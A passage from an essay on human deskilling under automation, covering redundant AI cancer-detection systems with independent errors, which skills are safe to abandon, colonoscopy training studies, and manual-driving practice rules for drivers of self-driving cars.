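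A second machine can provide capacity more cheaply than people can, as long as it makes different errors. Suppose the first machine misses 200 of 10,000 cancers and the second also misses 2 per cent. If their errors are independent, they will miss only about 4 of the same cancers. If half of the first machine's misses come from shared training data, that number rises to about 102. Products with different names could easily use the same underlying model, so a buyer should ask where the second machine's data came from and test both machines on the same difficult cases.

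Important tasks usually need more than one safeguard. A hospital might use a second machine to keep working through an outage, a small group of experts to train newcomers and investigate disagreements, and an annual drill to check that the plan works. Annual drills alone are a poor way to maintain a difficult skill, because one day a year is too little practice.

### Skills that can be let go

People have always abandoned skills, usually without regret. Hardly anyone needs to know how to stop a lift level with the floor by hand, because a broken lift can stay where it is while passengers use the stairs or wait for an engineer. A skill is fairly safe to lose if the machine can stop without causing harm and the work can wait or be done another way. It is also safer to lose if the method is well documented and quick to relearn, or if another profession still uses it, as merchant officers continued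 to navigate by the stars.

Besides wages, keeping up an obsolete method takes practice time that could be spent learning to test the new one. Learning with a machine may even produce better professionals. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with detection software got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors.

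One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, summed up the case for not worrying about the Polish findings as "who cares if more cancer is identified", then replied that an unsupervised AI could make its own mistakes on a massive scale. The Polish figures don't clearly show that AI finds more, since the doctors found adenomas in no more patients with the software than they had before it arrived. If AI does find more, losing the unaided skill may be acceptable, provided that someone can still measure what the AI misses.

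Driving is harder to classify. If an automated car can always pull over safely and someone can come to fetch it, nobody is endangered when its passengers forget how to drive. But Britain's new law will let some cars hand control back to the person inside. Casner (2014) argued that car automation would suffer from the same loss of skill as aviation, and to a greater degree, because drivers have fewer safety nets and less time to respond.

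Pilots have to meet recency rules, which are meant to limit this loss of skill. American pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good weather, but after six months without practice they may not fly by instruments. Driving licences generally have no such rule. A government that relies on motorists to take over from self-driving cars could require some hours of manual driving each year, or approve only cars that never need their help.
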